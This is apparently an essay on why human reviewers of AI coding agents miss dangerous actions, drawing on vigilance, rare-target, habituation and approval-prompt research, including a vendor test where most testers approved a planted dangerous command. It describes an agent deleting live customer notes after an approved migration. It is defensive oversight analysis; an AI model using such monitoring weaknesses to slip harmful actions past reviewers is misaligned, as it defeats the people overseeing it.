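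According to motivational accounts, detection falls because people find watching closely less and less worth the effort, though they still could do it. They may watch correctly for hours without any visible reward, so they put in less effort or become more reluctant to respond. Feedback helps, which fits this explanation, because it gives each decision a visible result. Mackworth's failed attempts to urge people on suggest that encouragement alone doesn't make the work feel worthwhile.

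Researchers can test these accounts against each other by keeping the display the same and giving people more to do. The overload account predicts that a more engaging task will produce the same decrement or a larger one, while underload theories predict a smaller one. A motivational account also predicts a smaller decrement if frequent responses make the task more rewarding. Unlike the others, it predicts that if the stakes rise late in a session, performance will recover at once, without rest or any change in the task.

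*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) reports an experiment relevant to the first prediction. Dots moved along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen and normally turned aside before reaching it. Participants pressed a button to deflect any dot of a given colour that failed to turn. Half of the dots of that colour failed to turn in one condition, and only 6% did in the other. Each condition lasted about half an hour, and each 110-second block contained the same number of dots.

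When failures were frequent, participants missed 29% of them in the first block, then improved and levelled off at about 17%. When failures were rare, misses rose from 40% in the first block to 76% in the last. The rare condition had only two failures per block, so its percentages are rough, but the gap between the two conditions grew steadily. Half an hour of watching dots did not wear participants out when failures were frequent enough to keep them busy.

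This result counts against the simplest form of the overload theory, but it doesn't prove that boredom was the cause, because people who seldom see a target also learn to expect few. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies supporting the idea that people start a session overestimating how common targets are. As they learn the true rate, their criterion for responding rises and they respond less often, even without fatigue or boredom.

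Thomson and colleagues have also proposed a theory that combines overload and underload. As Guidetti and colleagues summarize it, total attention stays constant, but people's thoughts tend to drift back to their own concerns, and people become less able to control this over time. On this account, off-task thoughts do harm only when they take up attention the task needs. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will cover every case, and they expect several causes to operate at once. A developer waiting for a slow agent is more likely to be bored than overloaded, while an analyst with hundreds of alerts to review may well have too much to process.

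### Which tasks produce a larger decrement

Much of the research on task features concerns the event rate, the number of items, dangerous or safe, that a person must check per minute. Another important feature is whether the person can judge an item from what is in front of them (a simultaneous task) or has to compare it with something they remember (a successive task).

Parasuraman tested the effects of memory demand and presentation rate in an experiment with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people listened to bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and people reported any that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms fell over 45 minutes in all four conditions, which suggests that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting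 a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

A meta-analysis by See and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. The table shows the average loss of sensitivity for each kind of task, with the number of conditions in brackets. Sensory signals are changes in properties such as brightness or loudness, and symbolic signals are letters, digits or words.

| How people judge an item | Event rate | Sensory signals | Symbolic signals |
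|---|---|---|---|
| From the current display | Low | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| From the current display | High | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| Against a remembered standard | Low | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Against a remembered standard | High | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

When people must compare sensory signals with a remembered standard, the loss is much larger at a high event rate, as Parasuraman's experiment would suggest. But the largest loss is in slow tasks that need no memory. Guidetti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Desmond and others with pairs of digits, in which performance fell more steeply when people could compare the digits directly than when they had to remember an earlier pair. Memory load therefore doesn't guarantee a larger decrement.

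Reading a log belongs mainly in the table's lower right corner, because the words are symbols and a reader can spot many dangers only by remembering an earlier standard, such as the user's request or the name of the test database. The meta-analysis had only eight such conditions, and its figures may overstate the loss of sensitivity for the reasons that Thomson and colleagues gave. A simple change to the software could still reduce the memory load. If the log displayed "expected database: shop-test" beside "connected to shop-production", the reader could compare the two names without recalling either.

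The log reader also has an advantage because entry 43 remains in the saved log, whereas Mackworth's double step was over in a second. In a 1971 review of the field, Broadbent concluded that detections don't decline when a signal stays in view until the person responds. But the entry stays in view only while it is on the reader's screen. If she watches the agent's output live, new lines push the warning out of sight, and she has to scroll back to see it.

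### How closely a log review resembles a watch

*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* suggests that people might become more likely to download malware as they work through an email inbox. It also warns that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and have a low workload, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to an office. Experiments on cyber defence are closer to log review, because analysts in that field search network records and automated alerts, most of them harmless, for a few real attacks.

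*A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three experimental tasks that imitated network defense work. In the first, McIntire and colleagues had 20 military and civilian cyber defenders complete four 40-minute sessions. The defenders watched for three suspicious combinations of network address and port number, which they had memorised, and for a traffic graph crossing a red line. Their performance began to decline in under 20 minutes.

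In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 participants recruited from an air force base and the surrounding area watched a display of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes without a break. Entries moved down the screen as new ones arrived, and participants pressed a key when a new entry matched one already on display. The display changed 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of the changes contained a match. Six participants worked under each of the four combinations.

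| Matches | Changes per minute | Minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 5% | 16 | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| 20% | 8 | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 20% | 16 | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Average | | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

On average, detection held steady for half an hour and then dropped by 11 percentage points, so the curve looks different from Mackworth's. The groups were too small to show whether the decline really differed between conditions. In the slow condition with few matches, for instance, six people each had four matches to find in every ten minutes, so the fall from 96% to 75% means that together they found 18 out of 24 instead of 23.

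Pace affected detection more than time on task did. Participants detected 89% of matches at the slow rate and 66% at the fast one. They had three seconds to respond, and any later response counted as a miss. A log reader has no such deadline and can stop to think about a puzzling entry.

Sawyer and colleagues point out that self-pacing has limits in real security work. Analysts may choose how long to spend on each item, but the number of alerts and staff determines how fast they must work overall. The same applies to log review. A colleague with less than four minutes for the sixty entries in the shop's log must read about 16 a minute, the same as the fast rate in the experiment, and each entry contains more to understand than the experiment's items did.

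Guidetti and colleagues criticise all three tasks as oversimplified. Analysts use several screens, weigh alerts against one another and may work for more than ten hours a day, so a 40-minute exercise might feel like a rest. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* describes a later task meant to be more realistic. The 25 participants came from a cyber-security research cooperative and a group of trainee network analysts. They used three screens to respond to signs of intrusion, rate the severity of alerts and report unusual numbers of alerts.

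Participants' performance improved over time when the task stayed at its highest difficulty, and declined only when the task grew harder. That decline is weak evidence of a vigilance decrement, because people would probably also do worse on a harder task when fresh. The improvement shows that practice on a varied and meaningful task can outweigh any effect of time, at least for a while.

Darr's thesis compared a monitoring task with an inspection task in computer simulations with 68 university students. The results suggested that complexity may reduce hits, but also reduce false alarms and the decline in performance over time. A log reader might therefore miss more warnings than Mackworth's participants missed double steps, but her performance might decline less over an hour. A company that compared only her first and last reviews of the day could find no decline and overlook poor detection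 in both.

### A single failure in a reliable system

The shop's log contains one serious mistake among 60 actions, but even the participants with the fewest signals in the cyber experiment had four to find every ten minutes. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) is closer to the developer's situation. Its participants monitored an automated system that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Some did a simple monitoring task, some a complex one, and some the complex one alongside other tasks.

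More people detected the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. This was true for the simple task and for the complex task done alongside other work, but people who had only the complex task were equally likely to detect the failure in either period. Because each person had only one failure to detect, the experiment can't show whether those who missed a late one had become worse at telling a failure from normal operation, needed more evidence before reporting one, or had looked away.

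A developer who does other work while her agent runs is most like the participants who had several tasks. A colleague who only audits the log is more like those who had the complex task alone, and on this evidence her detection rate may not fall much in half an hour. She could lose that advantage if the company simplified her job to watching a screen for red lines, since participants with the simple task also did worse late in the session.

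Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people became substantially worse at detecting an automated system's failures after about 20 minutes when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The researchers described this poor monitoring as complacency. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied.

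According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of automation complacency describe a person who monitors an automated system, checks it less often than she should, and performs poorly as a result. Both novices and experts become complacent, and complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the work by hand.

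Complacency, unlike the vigilance decrement, depends on trust in a machine. Mackworth's participants had no assistant to rely on, yet their performance still fell. Someone who trusts an agent may check too little from the first minute. The two can combine, because each successful action adds to both the time spent watching and the agent's good record. By action 44, the developer has seen the agent do dozens of things without trouble, and she has her own work to do.

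Missing one warning doesn't show that a reviewer was complacent. Complacency is defined against a standard for how often she should have checked, and someone who samples a reliable system at a sensible rate will still miss an occasional failure. To test for complacency, a company would have to set such a standard and record whether reviewers opened the output of earlier actions, as well as whether they caught the dangerous one. It would also need to separate the effects of time and repetition. If reviewers block fewer dangerous actions after 50 prompts, the cause could be the time they have spent reviewing, the number of prompts they have answered or the trust they have built up in the agent. An experimenter could separate the first two by giving one group 50 prompts in ten minutes and another group the same 50 over two hours.

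## How the rarity of dangerous actions changes what reviewers catch

Even a rested reviewer with no deadline can miss a dangerous action because she so rarely sees one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People are more likely to miss a target when prevalence, the share of items that contain one, is low. In the shop's log, one action in 60 was dangerous. If a company's agents work well, its reviewers may see far fewer than that, much like doctors who read mammograms. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, North American doctors can expect three or four cancers in every 1,000 women they screen.

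### How steeply misses rise

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. The doctors had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in their daily work, as many as 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Rarity may not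 account for the whole gap, because a test session differs from a working day in other ways too. A mammogram stays in view until the doctor moves on, so keeping a signal on the screen doesn't seem to protect against the effects of rarity, though it may protect against the effects of time.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested security officers with X-ray images of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers checked five sets of bags, and guns, knives and bombs were rare in all but the fourth. The officers detected threats better in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. This lasting improvement is one reason to plant test items among a reviewer's real ones.

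Few experiments have used targets as rare as one in 1,000. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) came close, using data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty kinds each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection fell by roughly the same amount each time an item became ten times rarer.

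Each of these percentages is for one kind of illegal item, and the players saw other illegal items more often. Agent reviewers may likewise see some problems often and others rarely. A developer who regularly stops her agent from editing the wrong file could still overlook its first attempt to delete live data.

In 2018 Sawyer and Hancock found a prevalence effect in a simulated office job. Each participant handled 300 emails containing personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each participant in that group received only three. Sawyer and Hancock described a "prevalence paradox", in which software that filters out most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest.

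### Stricter judgements and shorter searches

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds that figure in a leading explanation of the prevalence effect. The identification threshold, called the criterion in signal detection theory, is how much evidence a searcher needs before judging that an item is a target. The quitting threshold is how long a searcher looks before deciding that nothing is there. A log reader with a strict criterion might read the warning in entry 43 and decide that it is probably routine, while a reader who quits early never reaches that entry.

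Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1% to 30% and one near 50%. People adopted a much stricter criterion when targets were rare, with an average difference of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity didn't reliably change. The shift in criterion grew with the gap in prevalence, and the researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

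The average of 1.8 may be too high, because small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, a common sign that researchers have left weak results unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most low-prevalence conditions used rates between 2% and 5%, so the analysis is a weaker guide to dangers that occur once in 1,000 actions.

Stopping a search early lowers both hits and false alarms, and so does a stricter criterion for reporting a target, so researchers use response times and eye tracking to tell the two apart. When targets are rare, people decide faster that nothing is there. They also look directly at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019).

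How quickly people found earlier targets also affects when they stop searching. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers controlled how soon people found targets by secretly inserting them partway through a search. When people usually found targets quickly, they gave up sooner on displays without one and looked at fewer items. A developer whose earlier problems were all obvious from the command in the prompt might likewise stop opening the output of previous actions.

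Haste may cause some misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people get used to answering quickly when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting misses when given the chance. But in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they could correct their answers. An undo option would help with hasty approvals only if the reviewer notices her error and the action is reversible.

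### Rarity, time and wandering attention

Sessions with few targets are also duller, so the prevalence effect could be a vigilance problem. Chan and Chan designed a series of experiments to separate the two. In the first (Chan and Chan, 2022, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*), students watched 35 discs that kept changing colour and pressed a key when they saw one turn green. Each disc stayed green for about two seconds. Discs turned green 60 times in one 15-minute session and 10 times in the other. The students missed a larger share of the green discs in the session with 10, whichever session came first. Time on task can't explain the difference, because the sessions were equally long. Early quitting can't explain it either, because the display kept running until the end.

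In the second experiment, students watched for two kinds of target, green bars and upright bars. Every session had 70 targets, 60 of one kind and 10 of the other. The students missed more of whichever kind was rarer. A drop in general alertness should have affected detection of both kinds, so it can't explain this result. In a later experiment, Chan and Chan measured alertness separately by asking students to detect flashes. They found no difference in alertness between sessions where targets were frequent and sessions where they were rare, although students still missed more of the rare targets.

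Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. The researchers followed a quarter of the displays with a question about whether the person had just been thinking about something else. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a T, the 10% group reported more mind wandering than the 50% group. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence added little to predictions of who would miss a target.

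Dewis and colleagues still think that prevalence probably also has some direct effect, because the margins between their models were often small. They measured mind wandering without controlling it, so their experiment can't establish how many misses it caused. Chan and Chan's second experiment supports a direct effect, since mind wandering should make people miss common and rare targets alike. If prevalence does have a direct effect, finding plenty of minor problems might hold agent reviewers' attention but still leave them poor at spotting a rare, serious one.

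### The criterion that minimises cost

Missing more dangers when they are rare can be rational. Stopping a safe action also does harm, and a reviewer who objects on slight evidence will do so often if nearly every action is safe. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate the criterion, or how much evidence to require before objecting, that minimises the total expected harm from missed dangers and wrongly stopped actions.

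Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes two minutes, a miss costs 100 minutes. The reviewer should stop an action when the expected cost of allowing it exceeds the expected cost of stopping it. That happens when her impression of the action is more than β times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a safe one:

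β = (safe actions ÷ dangerous actions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

β = 999 × 1/50 ≈ 20

With two bell curves of equal width, her impressions reach this ratio at the criterion

c = ln(β) / d′

If her d′ is 2, the best criterion is about 3.0/2, or 1.5. Her hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.5), or about 31%, and her false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−2.5), or about 0.6%. Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. So even with the best criterion, she lets through more than two-thirds of the dangerous actions.

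Over a million actions, she would stop about 310 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and 6,250 safe ones. If each missed dangerous action counts as 50 false alarms, her errors would equal about 41,000 false alarms, compared with 50,000 if she approved everything. A reviewer with the same d′ and a criterion of 0 would stop 84% of the dangerous actions, but also about 158,000 safe ones. That reviewer's errors would equal about 166,000 false alarms, more than three times the total from approving everything.

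The table shows the best criterion for other miss costs and other values of d′, still with one dangerous action in 1,000:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | d′ | Best c | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 38 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 50 | 3 | 1.0 | 69% | 0.6% | 9 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.7 | 89% | 0.3% | 3 |
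| 500 | 2 | 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 120 |
| 5,000 | 2 | −0.8 | 96% | 42% | 440 |

When a miss does more harm, the reviewer should catch more dangerous actions, but she has to stop many more safe ones too. If each false alarm takes two minutes, a miss in the last row is as bad as losing about four working weeks, which may be closer to the value of 41,280 customer notes. She should then stop 42% of safe actions, which few developers would tolerate for long. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 more than doubles the hit rate without adding false alarms. Showing "shop-production (live)" in the approval prompt could raise d′ this way by making dangerous migrations easier to tell from safe ones.

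Prevalence alone also makes a large difference. If one action in 60 were dangerous, as in the shop's log, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm should stop 82% of dangerous actions instead of 31%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the prevalence and how bad each kind of error is, and that she responds correctly to both, but people may not respond correctly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which prevalence affected people's searches more than reward did when the two conflicted, although unequal rewards did help them find rare targets. Telling reviewers that a miss is very harmful may therefore change their decisions less than the table suggests.

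### False alarms and trust in warnings

Rarity also makes most warnings false, even those from good software. Anthropic's two-stage classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and flags 0.4% of safe ones. If 1,000 of a million actions were dangerous, it would flag 830 dangerous actions and about 4,000 safe ones, so only 17% of its warnings would be true.

CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter on airport security research, reports an experiment comparing three automated systems of differing reliability that detect explosives in cabin baggage and leave a person to judge each alarm on the screen. How often operators complied with an alarm depended on how likely an alarmed bag was to contain explosives. When operators were poor at finding explosives unaided, a highly reliable system improved detection. CASRA advises giving operators clear instructions if fewer than half of the alarmed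 bags are likely to contain explosives.

This advice also suits agent warnings, because a warning that is usually false can still be worth obeying. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer should stop an action whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. She should heed a warning that is true 17% of the time, even though five out of six such warnings will waste her time. With a rule such as "after any warning, check which database is connected", she would not have to work this out at every prompt.

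Ignoring the warning makes sense below the break-even point. Suppose the shop's migration tool also printed its warning about lost notes for the test database, and the agent ran 200 test migrations for every live one. Only 0.5% of the warnings would then concern real notes. The developer would have good reason to stop acting on the warnings, and she would probably ignore the ones about real notes too. Limiting the warning to the live database would prevent this without her having to change her behaviour.

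Dangerous actions are even rarer among those the classifier doesn't flag. In the example above, about 170 would remain among 995,000 actions, or one in 5,900. A log reader with a d′ of 2 who weighs misses against false alarms as before should then catch only about 8% of them, assuming that she and the classifier tend to miss different things. Because of this prevalence paradox, the company can't expect a human reader to catch most of what the classifier missed, though it is still much safer with the classifier than without it.

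### When people widen the category instead

Rarity sometimes makes people more willing to call something a target. In 2018 Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items that varied along a continuous range, one at a time. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline items they had left out before. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change. An agent reviewer who hasn't seen real damage for months might similarly start reporting an agent for deleting its own temporary files.

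Whether people get feedback seems to determine which way they shift. In a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) reports two versions of a search for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who learned after each display whether they were right missed a larger share of targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. The 98 who got no feedback missed about the same share whether targets were rare or common, but raised more false alarms when they were rare. Cox suggests that people with feedback know targets are rare, whereas people without it suspect they are missing some.

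Other results are less clear-cut. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found more misses at low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item increases the shift towards a stricter criterion. They also cite experiments on road hazards and cancer cells in which withholding feedback removed this shift but didn't reliably make people widen the category. There is stronger evidence that people widen the category when sorting items along a range than when searching.

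Nobody in these experiments reviewed an AI agent, but the experimental conditions suggest where each effect is more likely. A developer who answers prompts gets something like feedback after every approval, because the command runs and the work continues. That feedback can be misleading. After the agent deleted the customer notes, she saw 212 passing tests, which seemed to confirm that she was right to approve. So she is likely to need stronger evidence before she judges an action dangerous, and to miss more dangerous actions.

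A colleague who audits logs for actions that "went beyond the user's instructions" is more likely to widen the category, because it has no sharp boundary and she may never learn whether her verdicts were right. If she widens it as clear violations become rarer, the number she reports each month could stay level while the agents improve. The company could check for this by occasionally asking her to judge old logs again without seeing her earlier verdicts.

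## How repeated approval prompts lose their effect

With each harmless approval, the developer learns that danger is rare, and the next prompt looks more familiar. The prompt for the migration had the same layout, question and options as the prompts for the harmless commands before it. Psychologists call it habituation when a response weakens because the same stimulus is repeated. Developers use the term approval fatigue for any decline in scrutiny over many prompts, whatever the cause. The remedy depends on the cause, since rest helps a tired reviewer, but someone who has stopped noticing the prompt may need one that looks different.

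### How quickly a warning becomes familiar

Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and their co-workers have studied habituation to computer warnings with functional MRI, which uses blood oxygen levels to estimate activity in each part of the brain. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply as early as the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each later exposure. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression, and Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) treat it as the neural form of habituation in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*.

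For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of every warning. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day, unchanged. Another twenty, called polymorphic warnings, also appeared four times a day but looked different each time, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also showed 20 new pictures of ordinary software each day as a baseline, because fatigue should reduce responses to new pictures as well as repeated ones.

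Participants' eyes came to rest on an image 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the researchers' model, each repeat within a session reduced the number of eye fixations by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one.

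*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, reports the same five-day experiment and concludes that habituation is an obligatory response of the brain, not wilful carelessness. That is a reason not to blame the developer for paying less attention to her seventh prompt than to her first, but it doesn't mean she couldn't have read it. On the fifth day, participants still looked at each image for about two of the three seconds, perhaps because they had to give a rating.

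### Three weeks of app permissions

The scans measured attention but not how people act on a warning. To study their actions, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and asked students to download, try and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started, and they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

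The analysis covers 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission warnings, about five a day each. Of these warnings, 2,695 contained a forbidden permission. About half the students always saw the same warning design, while the others saw one that kept changing. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% among students who saw the same design and 76% among those who saw the changing one.

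In the study's statistical model, each further warning with the unchanging design multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.973. From the model's estimated starting rate of 89%, 71 warnings lower the rejection rate to about 54%, close to the observed rate. A break of a day or more raised the odds by about as much as 29 warnings had lowered them. That estimate is imprecise, and the benefit was temporary, as the odds kept falling with further warnings.

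Habituation probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The researchers had checked the apps, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings meant little. Rejecting an app also meant finding another one to review. But both groups had these reasons to become careless, and the researchers had assigned students to the two designs at random. The final gap of 21 percentage points is therefore good evidence that the constant appearance itself contributed to the decline. The 11-point fall in the group that saw changing designs could have come from habituation to those designs, boredom or what the students had learned about the apps.

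These students had advantages over the shop's developer because they knew which words to look for and more than a third of their warnings contained those words. The developer has no list of words to look for, and nothing in the prompt for `npm run migrate` would have been on one.

### When ordinary notifications do the damage

The developer may already be used to a warning the first time she sees it. Programs use the same boxes and buttons for warnings as for routine messages, so a habit of dismissing the routine ones can carry over. Psychologists call this generalization. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested it in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 people recruited online. Participants had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as a cartoon or a photograph. After each picture, a small notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue."

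Each participant saw one security message, which seemed to come from a website. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see it either after the first picture, when no notifications had appeared, or after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. They also varied how closely the message resembled the score notification. A request for the user's location was the most similar, and a message about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside a document) was among the least similar.

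People who had dismissed the notifications paid less attention to the security message and were less likely to choose the safe option, although they had never seen that message in the task before. This carry-over depended on how similar the notifications and the message looked. To check for fatigue, Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. Fatigue should weaken responses to the picture too, and they ruled it out based on this comparison. But the task took about five minutes, which is too short to show how fatigue affects someone who approves prompts all afternoon.

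In *The Fog of Warnings*, a later paper with nearly the same title, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) add two field experiments and another brain-scanning experiment. They report that software developers can reduce the carry-over by making warnings look or work differently from notifications. They also argue that carry-over can happen even when a person can consciously tell the two apart. The developer approving an agent's actions could therefore know that a database migration is more serious than a test run, yet respond to both prompts in the same way because the boxes are identical.

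### Dialogs that make people look

Changing a whole warning can bring back attention without directing it to the part that matters. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested "attractors", changes to a dialog that draw the eye to the information most important for the decision. Some were purely visual, while others temporarily blocked the potentially dangerous choice so that people would look at the key information first. The researchers compared the attractors in three experiments, with different participants for each design.

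They also measured habituation by showing people the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession and then changing its message. Only 14% of users noticed the change immediately, according to the review by Vance and colleagues. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up the next year, compared four frequencies of exposure. Showing the dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed the change at once by about two-thirds.

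This test resembles the developer's situation at action 44, where the frame around the prompt stayed the same and only the command inside it changed. An attractor for her prompt might keep "Yes" inactive until she had selected the database's name from a short list, so that she had to read the one field that distinguished the live database from the test copy. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested ordinary security dialogs, so their experiments don't show how long an attractor would keep working on someone who sees it many times a day. If every prompt required the same selection, she might learn to make it without thinking, too.

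### A dangerous prompt for 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest published test of approval prompts for an AI agent. Anthropic ran the test before making auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

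Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier. The testers blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had blocked. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

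| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the classifier and a tester had reviewed every command, with either able to block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped by itself. Testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116. People and the classifier may therefore tend to overlook the same dangers, which would make a human a weaker second check than the separate detection rates suggest. However, six cases are few, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a handful of deceptive ones could have produced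 the overlap.

#### The fall during a session

Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout.

Habituation would produce a fall like this, but so could several other things. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people. Anthropic doesn't say in the post that it randomised the position of the command, as Vance and colleagues did with their Batman task. If the software inserted the command after a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, hasty testers would have answered more prompts by then than careful ones, and would also be more likely to approve it. The figures would then fall as the number of prompts rose, even if no individual tester had become less careful. Anthropic also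 doesn't say how many testers were in each group, so readers can't judge how precise the 5% is.

The post doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate (how often they stopped safe commands) either, so readers can't tell whether d′ fell or the criterion rose. Suppose the early testers stopped 3% of safe commands. With 17% of dangerous commands stopped, their d′ would be about 0.9. If the later testers also stopped 3% of safe commands, their d′ would be only about 0.2, close to guessing. But if they stopped 0.5% of safe commands, their d′ would still be 0.9 and only their criterion would have changed.

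#### Most of the misses came early too

Repetition within the session can account for only a small part of the testers' failure to block the command. Even those who got it early in the session approved it 83% of the time. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as this early group, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline during sessions explains about 36 of the 910 misses.

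Some testers may have brought habits from years of using other software, which would fit the research on generalization. They also had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and belonged to no real project. A developer might look harder at a command that could destroy her own work, but she wouldn't have the testers' reason to be careful, which was that someone was evaluating them. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

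Students in the app store study initially rejected 87% of risky apps. The researchers had told them what to reject and checked that they remembered, whereas the testers received no such instruction. The tasks differ in too many other ways for the gap in results to show how much instructions help, but it suggests that a person who isn't looking for danger can miss it on the first prompt.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it published the experiment to support a change to its own product. An outside vendor collected the answers, which reduces one risk of bias, but the choice of commands, tasks and testers could still have favoured the classifier. The classifier's 89% catch rate also applies only to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. It caught 83% of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

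### What a 97% approval rate can't show

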